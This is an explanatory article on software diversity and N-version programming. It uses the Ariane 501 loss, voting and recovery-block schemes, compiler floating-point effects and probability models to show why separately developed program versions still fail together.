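# Software Diversity and N-Version Programming: What Different Teams, Compilers and Code Generators Do to Common Failures

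## Why copies of a program fail together, and the idea of different versions

Software diversity means running two or more programs that do the same job but were written or built differently, so that one mistake does not make them all fail. In its best-known form, N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to one specification, and the system runs them all on the same input and compares their outputs or takes a vote. A cheaper form uses different compilers, or different compiler settings, to produce executables with different machine code from a single source program. Engineers have built diverse software into railway signalling, airliner flight controls and nuclear reactor protection. The protection this gives depends on which mistakes the programs still share. Identical copies share all of them, and a rocket was lost in 1996 after its copies of one program failed together.

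### The loss of Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion and sends the data to the main computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby. The main computer was meant to switch to the standby unit as soon as the active one failed. Lions, who chaired the official inquiry, reported in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the standby unit stopped first, at 36.7 seconds. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

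Both units had failed while converting a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The number, an internal value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, had grown past 32,767, the largest value the integer format can hold. The conversion raised an exception, the processor's signal that it cannot complete an operation normally. The specification required a unit that encountered any exception to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The active unit therefore sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

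The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and its developers had known that such conversions could overflow. Their analysis found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly because the computer's workload was limited to 80 per cent, and partly because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. On Ariane 4 the velocity-related value stayed within bounds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The code that failed aligned the unit on the ground before launch and had no use after liftoff. It kept running for some 40 seconds of flight only because Ariane 4 had needed that in case of a late hold in the countdown.

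According to Lions, the rule to shut down a unit that the rocket could not fly without came from the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If an exception means that a component has broken, it is rational to switch that unit off and rely on its twin. Here nothing had broken, and the rule switched off two healthy units.

### What a copy protects against

A random hardware fault, such as a worn-out component, normally strikes one unit without affecting the one beside it. A design fault is a mistake somebody made while producing the system, so every copy contains it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program that has failed once on some input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. The failures can still look random because nobody knows in advance when such an input will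 arrive, but if two copies receive it, both will fail.

Specialists in fault-tolerant computing began work on a common vocabulary for faults and failures in 1980, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a refined version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. A fault is a defect in a program or device, and a failure is the wrong or missing output it causes. A fault can lie dormant for years until conditions activate it, and the one in the inertial units lay dormant through the Ariane 4 flights. The taxonomy also counts it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification demands but the specification is wrong, which fairly describes a guidance unit that shuts itself down in mid-flight as specified.

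Common-mode and coincident failures are easy to confuse. A common-mode failure is the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause, and Ariane 501 is a textbook case. A coincident failure occurs when two or more programs fail on the same input, even if different mistakes caused them to fail.

Copies do not always fail together, though. Many software faults become active only when the program and its operating system are in an unusual state, and two copies running loosely side by side may not be in that state at the same time. Littlewood and colleagues cite field records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, in which pairs of machines running the same software survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software. Plain duplication can therefore protect well against software faults that depend on timing and circumstance. It did not help on Ariane 501, because both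 inertial units measured the same rocket's acceleration along the same path, and a small difference between their readings could only have changed when each one stopped.

### N-version programming and what its founders assumed

Copying a program copies its faults, so the obvious remedy is to write the program again. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate human computers carry it out, preferably by different methods. In 1837 Charles Babbage proposed arranging a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways, punching a set of cards for each, and trusting the results if they agreed.

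The modern method came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Algirdas Avizienis had worked on reliable computing since 1961. Hardware designers already ran three identical channels and took the majority output, and in early 1975 the UCLA group began looking for a similar way to tolerate software faults. They first called their method "redundant programming", then changed the name to "N-version programming" within two years. Avizienis and Liming Chen described it in papers from 1977 and 1978. Individuals or groups would each write a program from the same initial specification without interacting over the work, using different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical.

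The method rested on what its founders called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". Avizienis later added a second conjecture, that even if two versions had related faults, differences between the programs might make their wrong answers differ, so a comparison would still catch the errors. Much of the method, as Avizienis describes it in 1990, is meant to make the first conjecture hold. Teams may not talk to each other. A coordinating team handles every question in writing and keeps the records, so that investigators can later search for "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake reaches two versions. These routes include casual conversation, a misleading manual and a faulty compiler that two teams both use.

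In 1984 Avizienis suggested that combining versions which had not gone through full verification and testing might give highly reliable software at lower cost. Whether that could work depends on how the conjecture is read, and Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes two assumptions. The modest one is that separate development produces different faults, which makes coincident failures less likely. The much stronger one is that failures are independent, so one version's failure on a random input does not change the probability that another version fails on it. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, then under independence the probabilities multiply and both fail together on one in a million. If they always fail on the same inputs, both fail together on one in a thousand, and the second version adds no reliability. The modest assumption allows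 almost any rate between these two.

It is not entirely clear which of the two assumptions the founders meant. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson complained that phrases like "low probability" and "not likely" can't be tested because they carry no number. They pointed out that much of the discussion still implied statistical independence, that Avizienis had in 1985 described errors in the versions' results as uncorrelated, and that some practitioners simply assumed independence. Their complaint seems fair. A designer who wants to claim an extremely low failure rate needs to multiply the versions' failure probabilities together, and the weaker assumption does not justify that. Knight and Leveson had by then tested the independence assumption on 27 versions of one program. Their 1985 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption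 of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported substantially more coincident failures than independence allows.

In the same decade as N-version programming, Brian Randell's group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne developed a rival method called recovery blocks. The system runs one program, applies an acceptance test to its result, and falls back on a differently written alternative if the test fails. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace the scheme to a 1975 paper, which later reappeared in a book as Randell (1978), *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*. Like the work at UCLA, recovery blocks were aimed at design mistakes left in the software as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

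### Where two programs can differ

Writing a program several times is expensive, since each version needs its own programmers and testing. A cheaper alternative is to write it once and use the compiler to produce different versions.

Programmers write source code, a text in a language such as C or Ada. A processor executes machine code, a sequence of very simple numbered instructions, such as loading a value, adding two values, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. A compiler translates source code into machine code. It first turns the text into an internal form of the program, then usually rearranges that form to make the program faster. Its last stage, the back end, turns the internal form into machine code for a particular processor. Many different instruction sequences are correct translations of the same source program, which makes automatic diversity possible.

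A miscompilation occurs when a compiler silently translates a correct source program into machine code that does not behave as the source program specifies. Undefined behaviour is instead the programmer's fault. It comes from an operation whose result the language standard leaves open, such as reading a variable in C before storing a value in it. Two compilers may then produce programs that give different answers, even though both compilers are correct.

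From here on, a version is a program written from a specification, separately from the other programs it runs beside. A variant is a program that a tool produces from an existing source program and that should behave identically to the original. The two inertial units on Ariane 501 ran copies of the same program, which are neither versions nor variants.

Versions and variants differ from their companions at different levels. Avizienis lists many things that a project can deliberately vary between teams, among them the programmers' training, their algorithms, their languages, their tools and their methods of testing, and in the limiting case the specification itself. Littlewood and colleagues, for their part, count as a software design fault any defect in the finished executable, whether it came from the specification, the coding, the compiler or a mix-up in configuration. Put in the order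 in which a program comes into being, the levels look like this:

| Level | What can differ | Example of a fault made at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Two specifications drawn up from the same needs | The specification omits the rocket's actual trajectory |
| Algorithm | The method of calculation | A formula loses precision when two inputs are nearly equal |
| Source code | The program text, and often its language | A conversion lacks protection against large numbers |
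| Compiler | The compiler, its back end or its settings | A miscompilation drops a necessary instruction |
| Memory layout | The addresses at which code and data sit | Two data areas receive overlapping addresses |
| Processor | The chip that executes the machine code | The divider circuit returns wrong digits for some operands |

When versions of a program are made different at one level, they still share every fault made above that level. Two compilers given the same source code start with the same mistakes in it, and two teams given the same specification inherit its errors. Bishop found that the specification was the major source of faults common to several versions in most of the early experiments.

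The rule does not apply in reverse, because diversity at a higher level may also help against faults at lower levels. Two separately written programs give the same compiler different text to translate, so a compiler fault that corrupts one may not affect the other. This protection depends on luck, which is why Avizienis listed the shared compiler among the fault leaks.

A shared fault also need not produce a shared failure. Suppose a source program reads a variable it never set. Every variant compiled from it contains that fault, but one may read a zero from the memory location and another some leftover number. Their outputs then differ, which exposes the fault. Much of what compiled variants can do about mistakes in source code depends on the same fault having different effects in different variants.

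### Recompiling the Ariane software

Suppose that the two inertial units had run variants from two different Ada compilers, with different memory layouts, on two makes of processor. Both would have computed the same oversized value, since it followed from the rocket's motion and a formula in the source code. The 16-bit destination was also set in the source code, and no correct compiler could make a larger number fit in it. Neither compiler would have added the missing protection. The rule that any exception must end in a shutdown came from the specification. With Ada's normal checks in force, both variants would therefore have raised an exception at the same conversion and shut down.

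The outcome might have been different on another processor. Ada lets programmers switch off its range checks to save time, and what an overflowing conversion does then depends on the machine. One processor may signal an error where another produces a wrong integer and continues. A unit with the second kind of processor might have kept running, and the wrong integer might have done no harm because the alignment result had no use in flight. Both units would still have contained the fault, and the rocket would have survived by chance, because nobody had chosen the hardware for that purpose.

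A separately written version would have had a better chance of avoiding the failure, because another team might have protected all seven variables or stored the value in a wider integer. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and required the system to shut down on any exception. Project partners at several contractual levels had also agreed to leave some variables unprotected, so a second team that asked whether this value needed protection would probably have received the same answer.

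The mistake was in the requirements, so it had to be caught at that level. Lions judged that a ground test that fed the unit simulated accelerations from the predicted flight would have exposed the failure. The inquiry's fourteen recommendations include putting trajectory data in the specification, running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and having sensors keep sending their best estimate whatever happens, but they do not include a second, separately written program.

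## How a multi-version system compares outputs and decides

On Ariane 5, the main computer relied on each inertial unit to report its own failure. An N-version system can't count on such a report, because a program with a fault usually keeps running and outputs a wrong number that looks like any other. The system has to find the error by comparing outputs and choose a result in time to use it.

### One cycle, step by step

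*N-Version Software Demonstration for Digital Flight Controls* (Mulcare and Barton, 1987) describes a small multi-version flight control system built at Lockheed-Georgia. Four programmers each wrote their own version of its pitch control software in Ada, and the four versions ran in parallel on one computer.

At the start of each cycle, every version must receive the same sensor readings, or correct versions will give different answers. If each computer has its own sensor, the computers usually exchange readings and each uses the middle one.

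The versions then run until they reach a comparison point, which Mulcare and Barton call a voting plane. The specification sets where in the program this point occurs. There, every version submits a particular value and waits for the others. The wait needs a limit. For versions on separate computers, Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, sets it at the longest time a message can take plus the largest difference between the computers' clocks. If messages take at most 2 milliseconds and the clocks stay within 0.1 milliseconds of each other, the vote takes place 2.1 milliseconds after its scheduled time. In *Software Diversity and Fault-Tolerance*, Rodriguez Retamosa and Saadatmand explain that the voter ignores any version that misses its deadline and uses the answers it has.

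After selecting a value, the system has to deal with any version that disagreed. In the Lockheed software, the selected value replaced any value outside the permitted limits, so the error did not carry over into the next calculation. This repairs only the values that reach a voting plane. A system of identical copies can vote on all of their memory and overwrite whatever is damaged, because the copies have the same memory contents. Separately written versions store their data in different forms, so this method does not work for them, and a wrong number inside one may remain and corrupt a later cycle.

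If a channel (a version together with the computer it runs on) keeps disagreeing with the others, the system may remove it. Butler advises having the other channels ignore its outputs. Letting one component switch another off is riskier, since a failure in the shutdown circuit could remove a healthy channel. For redundant hardware, waiting even a few minutes to see whether an error persists before removing a channel barely reduces reliability. If the cause is a design fault, the version may be wrong on one kind of input and right on all others, so removing it permanently would discard a mostly sound program.

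### Three voting rules

Exact majority voting selects the output that more than half of the versions produced, bit for bit. If three versions return 42, 42 and 17, the voter outputs 42 and marks the third version as wrong. The rule suits whole numbers and on-off commands, and it catches a difference of a single bit. It can fail when correct answers differ slightly. Three versions that calculate an angle by different formulas might return 20.12, 20.13 and 20.14 degrees, and an exact voter would find no majority.

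Voting within a tolerance treats two outputs as equal if they differ by no more than a set amount. With a tolerance of 0.05 degrees, the outputs 20.13, 20.14 and 25.00 contain one agreeing pair, and the voter can output either member of the pair or their average. With 20.00, 20.04 and 20.08, the middle output agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. The designer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a majority.

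Middle-value selection sorts the outputs and takes the middle one, so 20.13, 20.14 and 25.00 give 20.14. Butler justifies this by considering three outputs, one of which is faulty. If the faulty output is the highest or lowest, the middle value comes from a good channel. If the faulty output is in the middle, it lies between two good values and is close enough to use.

This rule always produces an output, but it doesn't identify the faulty channel. To do that, the designer also has to set a limit on how far a channel may differ from the middle value. Channels that read their sensors at different moments will differ even when nothing is wrong, by up to the sampling period multiplied by the fastest rate at which the output can change. With readings every 40 milliseconds and an output that can change by 5 degrees a second, healthy channels can differ by 0.2 degrees. The limit has to be at least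 that large to avoid false alarms, but raising it further means missing more faults. A channel whose output has frozen can go unnoticed for a long time if its value lies between the two good ones.

Butler therefore prefers exact voting, which needs no such limits, wherever the channels run identical software on synchronised clocks. Separately written versions can seldom use exact voting for calculated quantities, but variants compiled from one source program can if their compilers do not change the arithmetic.

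None of these rules can distinguish a correct majority from a wrong one. Two wrong versions must agree on a yes-or-no output, because there is only one wrong answer, but two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same number when the output has millions of possible values.

### Two channels or three

When the outputs of a two-channel system disagree, the system has detected a failure but cannot identify which channel is right, so the only cautious response is to stop. A system with three channels can mask a failure in one of them and keep running, because the two good channels outvote the bad one.

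Bishop compares the two arrangements on the pessimistic assumption that any two faulty versions fail in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that a version contains no faults. Three versions will mask every failure if at least two are free of faults, which has probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A pair that stops on disagreement is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.9, the triple is inadequate in 2.8 per cent of cases and the pair is unsafe in 1 per cent. The pair is safer but stops more often, because exactly one version is faulty in 18 per cent of pairs, and such a pair stops whenever the faulty version fails.

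Stopping is safe if the system has a harmless state that it can reach and stay in without the computer's help. A nuclear reactor can shut down, and a railway can set its signals to red. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and neither did Ariane 5.

An aircraft can keep flying after two computers disagree if it has several pairs of them. In the Airbus flight controls that Bishop describes, one computer in each pair monitors the other, which runs different software. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another takes over. This design needs no voter, but it uses more hardware because each shutdown removes a healthy computer along with the faulty one. The Boeing 777 instead selects the median of its flight computers' commands. Security systems that run compiled variants of a program also usually stop on disagreement, which their monitors detect by comparing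 the variants' requests to the operating system.

A fourth channel does not always help. If two of the four fail before the system has removed either, the vote can split two against two. Butler gives the example of a vote on whether to release a parachute. If the system removes the first failed channel before the second fails, the two working channels can still outvote the second.

### Recovery blocks

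Recovery blocks, the Newcastle method, use an acceptance test to check each result instead of comparing the outputs of different programs. The system saves its state before it runs the primary program. If the result fails the test, the system restores that state and runs an alternative on the same input, repeating this until a result passes or no alternatives remain. The primary might be a new, fast algorithm and the alternative an older, slower one with a better record.

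The decision then depends on the acceptance test. Rodriguez Retamosa and Saadatmand use sorting as an example. A complete test would check that the output list is in order and contains every item of the input, which can take a long time. A quicker test checks the order and compares the sum of the output with the sum of the input. That test would accept 1, 4, 4 as the sorted form of 5, 1, 3, because the list is in order and both sums are 9. For many outputs, no good test exists. A program can check a square root by squaring it, but it can often check only that a steering command is physically plausible.

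Rolling back also takes time, and the system must still meet its deadline when the primary fails and an alternative has to start from the beginning. Mulcare and Barton preferred N-version programming for flight control largely because of such time limits. A rollback also cannot undo an action in the outside world. If the program has sent messages since it last saved its state, the programs that received them may have to roll back too, and so may the programs they sent messages to, in a chain known as the domino effect.

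Recovery blocks have a clear advantage over voting when a problem has several correct answers, because the acceptance test can accept any of them, while a voter comparing the outputs may not find a match.

### The consistent comparison problem

Correct versions can disagree even when the specification seems to allow only one answer. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) traced this to decisions that depend on comparing calculated numbers. Computers store such numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so versions that calculate differently get slightly different results. If the exact result is on or very near a threshold, some versions will get a value above it and others a value below.

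Suppose a furnace controller must shut the fuel valve when the temperature is 800 degrees or more. Below that, it must set the valve to 40 per cent if the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute or more, and otherwise open it fully. The controller calculates the temperature and its rate of rise from sensor readings, and at one moment their exact values are 800 and 2.

| Version | Calculated temperature | Calculated rise per minute | Valve setting |
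|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800.00000001 | 2.00000000 | 0% |
| B | 799.99999999 | 2.00000001 | 40% |
| C | 799.99999998 | 1.99999999 | 100% |

The calculations differ by a few hundred-millionths of a degree, yet the three outputs cover the valve's whole range. No two agree within any sensible tolerance, so a majority voter would report a failure although all three programs are correct. Middle-value selection would give 40 per cent, which happens to be harmless here, but the method would not work if the outputs were three different routes.

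A combination of readings that lands exactly on a threshold can come up repeatedly, because sensors report a limited set of values, often in round steps, and engineers tend to choose round thresholds.

Rounding the numbers before comparing them does not help. If every version rounds its temperature to the nearest degree, the dividing line moves to 799.5, where 799.49999999 becomes 799 and 799.50000001 becomes 800. A margin of tolerance around the threshold also has an edge, and two nearly equal values can fall on opposite sides of it. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to guarantee consistent results when versions compare finite-precision numbers.

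The versions can avoid the problem by voting earlier. If they exchange their calculated temperatures and each compares the middle one with 800, they will all take the same branch. They must do the same with the rate of rise. But every team then has to calculate a temperature and then a rate, at points that the specification fixes, and a different method may not produce these intermediate values. Bishop acknowledges that these comparison points could make the designs less diverse, but considers it unclear by how much, because most of the faults found in experiments came from particular modules and from misunderstandings of the problem or the specification.

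The voter must compare related outputs as a set. For example, suppose three trains are approaching a station with two free platforms. Each of three versions correctly admits two trains, but each holds back a different one. If the voter decides each signal separately, every train has two votes out of three, and all three get a green light.

In many applications the problem does little harm. Bishop points out that railway signalling works mostly with on-off values, which involve no rounding. When a reactor is at the edge of its limits, both shutting it down and leaving it running are acceptable, and a disagreement only delays the decision until conditions change. Continuous control tends to correct itself, since fresh readings from the plant bring the versions back into agreement. The risk is greater where a program stores its decision. A version that has switched to landing mode while the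 others have not may keep giving different outputs long after the value that caused the switch has moved away from the threshold.

### How compilers cause the same disagreement

Two variants of one team's source program can produce different floating-point results even though neither contains a miscompilation. A C program in *comparing floating point numbers 2012 edition* (2012) calculates the number one from 0.1 in three ways, by repeated addition and by two forms of multiplication. It prints 1.000000119209290, 1.000000000000000 and 1.000000014901161, and these results can change with the compiler, its settings and the processor.

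One cause is extended precision. Older Intel-compatible processors do floating-point arithmetic in 80-bit registers, while a C program's ordinary "double" variables occupy 64 bits in memory. A number loses its extra digits when the compiler moves it from a register to memory. Two compilers, or one compiler at two optimisation levels, may move different numbers, so their results can differ.

Another is fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end, whereas separate instructions round twice. Suppose a program calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61 in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits. Separate instructions round the product from 5.6088 to 5.61, then subtract and get 0. The fused instruction subtracts from the unrounded product and gets −0.0012. If the program then tests whether the result is negative, the two variants take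 different branches.

Compilers may also reorder arithmetic to save time, which can change a floating-point result even when the two orders are mathematically equivalent. Adding 1 to 10¹⁷ in double precision gives 10¹⁷ again, because the format has no room for the last digit, and subtracting 10¹⁷ then leaves 0. If the compiler does the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

Compiler settings can prevent each of these differences. The options below are for GCC and Clang, two widely used C compilers, except where the table names another. Library functions such as sine and exponential need separate treatment because mathematical libraries round their results differently, whatever the compiler does.

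| Source of difference | How to prevent it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extended precision on 32-bit Intel-compatible processors | `-msse2 -mfpmath=sse`, already standard for 64-bit programs | The program no longer runs on very old processors |
| Fused multiply-add | `-ffp-contract=off` | Two instructions in place of one, and an extra rounding |
| Reordered arithmetic | Leave out `-ffast-math`; with Intel's compiler, set `-fp-model=precise` | Long sums can run several times slower, because the compiler can't split them into parallel parts |
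| Library functions | Link the same mathematical library into every variant | All variants share that library's faults |

With these precautions, the variants should perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the rounded result of each basic operation, so even different makes of processor will produce identical bits. The variants can still differ in their instructions, registers and memory layout. Exact voting becomes possible, and any mismatch indicates a real fault.

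Separately written versions have no equivalent remedy, because the differences in their arithmetic come from the programs themselves. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) still lists floating-point arithmetic among the method's practical difficulties.

### Faults in the voter and the inputs

Every version depends on the software or hardware that compares and distributes data. Mulcare and Barton identified the voter as a potential single point of failure. Using several different voters would reduce that risk, but they judged this too complex and used a single voter design. According to Butler, most of the problems in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, came from defects in the logic that managed its redundancy. Butler concludes that diversity can make a system more likely to fail as a whole, and that designers should probably use it only if they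 are prepared to prove mathematically that the managing logic is correct.

Input distribution can also fail, less obviously, when a faulty computer sends different readings to different computers. In Butler's example, three computers measure a quantity whose true value is 177, then exchange readings and take the middle one. The two good computers read 176 and 177. The faulty one sends 207 to one of them and 7 to the other. One good computer now has 176, 177 and 207, and selects 177. The other has 7, 176 and 177, and selects 176. Both have followed the rule correctly, but they calculate from different inputs. If the faulty computer also works from 176, an exact vote on the outputs will reject the good computer that selected 177. Writing different software for each computer would not prevent this, since the inputs differ before any version runs.

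A Byzantine fault is one that shows different values to different observers. NASA's *Test Stories* describes one on the Space Shuttle, where a cracked diode shortened some of the bits in messages to its computers. Whether a computer received a message correctly depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. Computer 4 was the first to miss bits, and it disagreed with the other three. As the crack widened, computer 2 began to miss bits too, and by then it and computer 4 had correctly received different sets of messages.

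The computers can detect conflicting messages from one sender by adding a second round of exchange, in which they pass on what they received. A system needs four electrically isolated units to survive one Byzantine fault, but not all of them have to be full computers. Draper Laboratory's fault-tolerant processor combines three processors with three relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each.

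## The probability that versions fail together

A vote among three versions fails when two of them fail on the same input. The benefit of the extra versions therefore depends on how often versions fail together. Probability theory can't give that frequency for a particular system, but it shows what the frequency depends on and why keeping the programmers apart is not enough to make it low.

### If failures were independent

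Suppose that each of three versions fails on a random input with probability *p*, that the failures are independent, and that the voter never fails. Exactly two versions can fail in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the result is about three in a million. The formula counts the system as failing even if the two wrong outputs differ and the voter detects the disagreement, which is appropriate when the system has no safe way to stop. An "input" can also be a sequence of sensor readings, such as those taken as a reactor goes from normal operation into an emergency.

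If versions failed independently, developers would need much less testing to show that a pair is reliable. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a tester who wants 99 per cent confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand must run about 4,600 realistic inputs without a failure. The number of inputs is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so a target of one in a million takes about 4.6 million. With independent failures, a developer could test two versions on 4,600 inputs each, multiply the two failure rates, and make roughly the same one-in-a-million claim for a pair that fails only when both versions do.

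### What Eckhardt and Lee proved

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed what happens when versions are developed truly separately. They imagined a large population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. A project picks its versions from these programs independently and at random.

The difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly picked program fails on input *x*. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a project can produce any one of four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If only the second and third programs fail on some input, the difficulty of that input is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

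Now take one particular input. Two separately picked programs both fail on it with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), because the picks are independent. But nobody knows which input will arrive next, so this has to be averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs in use. Writing E for that average, a single version fails with probability *p* = E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. So

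E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = *p*² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. So when inputs differ in difficulty, separately written versions fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

Two versions picked independently can still have dependent failures. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The coins don't affect each other, but their results are dependent because both are tossed under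 the same condition.

Versions of a program share the same input. If one version has failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives the example of a flight control program, which is harder to get right for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in calm air.

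### The same failure rate with different difficulty

Suppose that θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.01 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the others. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, whereas independence predicts 0.0001² = 10⁻⁸. Joint failure is therefore a hundred times more likely than independence predicts, though still a hundred times less likely than the failure of a single version. Once the first version has failed on an input, the second fails on it with probability 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

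A majority vote of three versions fails on a given input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, where θ is the probability that a single version fails on that input. This probability is 0.000298 on the hard inputs and averages about 3 × 10⁻⁶ over all inputs, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁸ if the versions failed independently.

The table keeps the failure rate of a single version at 0.0001 and changes only how the difficulty is spread.

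| Difficulty function | Both versions fail | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 on every input | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 on 1% of inputs | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 0.1 on 0.1% of inputs | 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| 1 on 0.01% of inputs | 10⁻⁴ | None |

A low failure rate therefore does not show that versions fail independently. In the last row, every program fails on the same few inputs, as would happen if the specification were wrong for those inputs and every team followed it.

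The gap grows with the number of versions. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they chose a distribution they considered reasonable. They assumed that about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 per cent of programs to fail. A single version then fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. A designer who assumed independence would order five versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below 10⁻⁹, but the model requires seventeen.

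Majority voting can make failure more likely than using a single version. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three versions fails on it with probability 0.648, and adding versions raises that probability towards 1. Such inputs can exist even when the overall failure rate is small. As long as no input causes more than half of the programs to fail, a majority vote is on average better than a single version. A system that works whenever any one of its versions works doesn't have this problem, because an extra version can't make it more likely to fail.

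The result is an average over all the pairs that a project might have produced. A particular pair may never fail together, or may do so much more often than the average. A developer can't use the model to tell which kind of pair they have, because nobody can measure θ for a new project without commissioning many versions and running them all. Littlewood and colleagues describe the main result as negative because a developer cannot simply multiply the two versions' failure rates and has to measure the pair instead.

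### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They considered two development methods, A and B, which might differ in programming language, algorithm or way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and two versions, one from each method, fail together with probability

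E[θ_A θ_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

To continue the example, suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.01 on 1 per cent of inputs, which may differ between methods, and 0 on the rest. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, 0.5 per cent of all inputs are hard for both, and the versions fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the methods share no hard inputs, the versions never fail together, although each still fails on one input in ten thousand.

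| Share of hard inputs common to both methods | Both versions fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One in a hundred | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| None | 0 | −10⁻⁸ |

If half of the hard inputs differ between two methods, the number of joint failures only halves. For failures to be independent, 99 per cent of the hard inputs would have to differ. Changing the programming language is unlikely to achieve this, since much of what makes an input hard lies in the problem itself. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could at present justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they think it reasonable to expect some difference between any two methods. This makes the Eckhardt and Lee result the pessimistic extreme.

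### Forcing the teams to differ

Forced diversity means requiring teams to use different methods, instead of just keeping them apart and hoping their methods differ. The aim is for each team's likely mistakes to affect different inputs.

There is a simple argument in its favour. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, so its average isn't either, and multiplying it out gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

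The left side is the joint failure probability of a mixed pair. The right side is the average of that probability for a pair made entirely with method A and a pair made entirely with method B. If a manager has no reason to prefer an all-A pair to an all-B pair, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and Miller proved this, along with a similar rule for larger systems that fail only when every version fails. For example, with five versions and three equally good methods, making two versions with A, two with B and one with C is better than making three with A, one with B and one with C.

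The condition that the methods be equally good matters. Suppose B's programs fail mostly on inputs that A's handle well, but also fail 2 per cent of the time on the inputs that are hard for A, where A's programs fail 1 per cent of the time. Although the methods are very different, one version from each method will fail together twice as often as two versions from A.

The argument also does not extend to voting. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 1 per cent of the total. Every program written with method A fails on groups 1 and 2, every B program on groups 2 and 3, and every C program on groups 3 and 1. Each program therefore fails on 2 per cent of inputs. A vote among three A programs would also fail on 2 per cent, because all three fail on the same inputs. With one program from each method, two of the three fail on each group, so the vote fails on 3 per cent. The example is artificial,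 but it shows why Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods in two-out-of-three systems.

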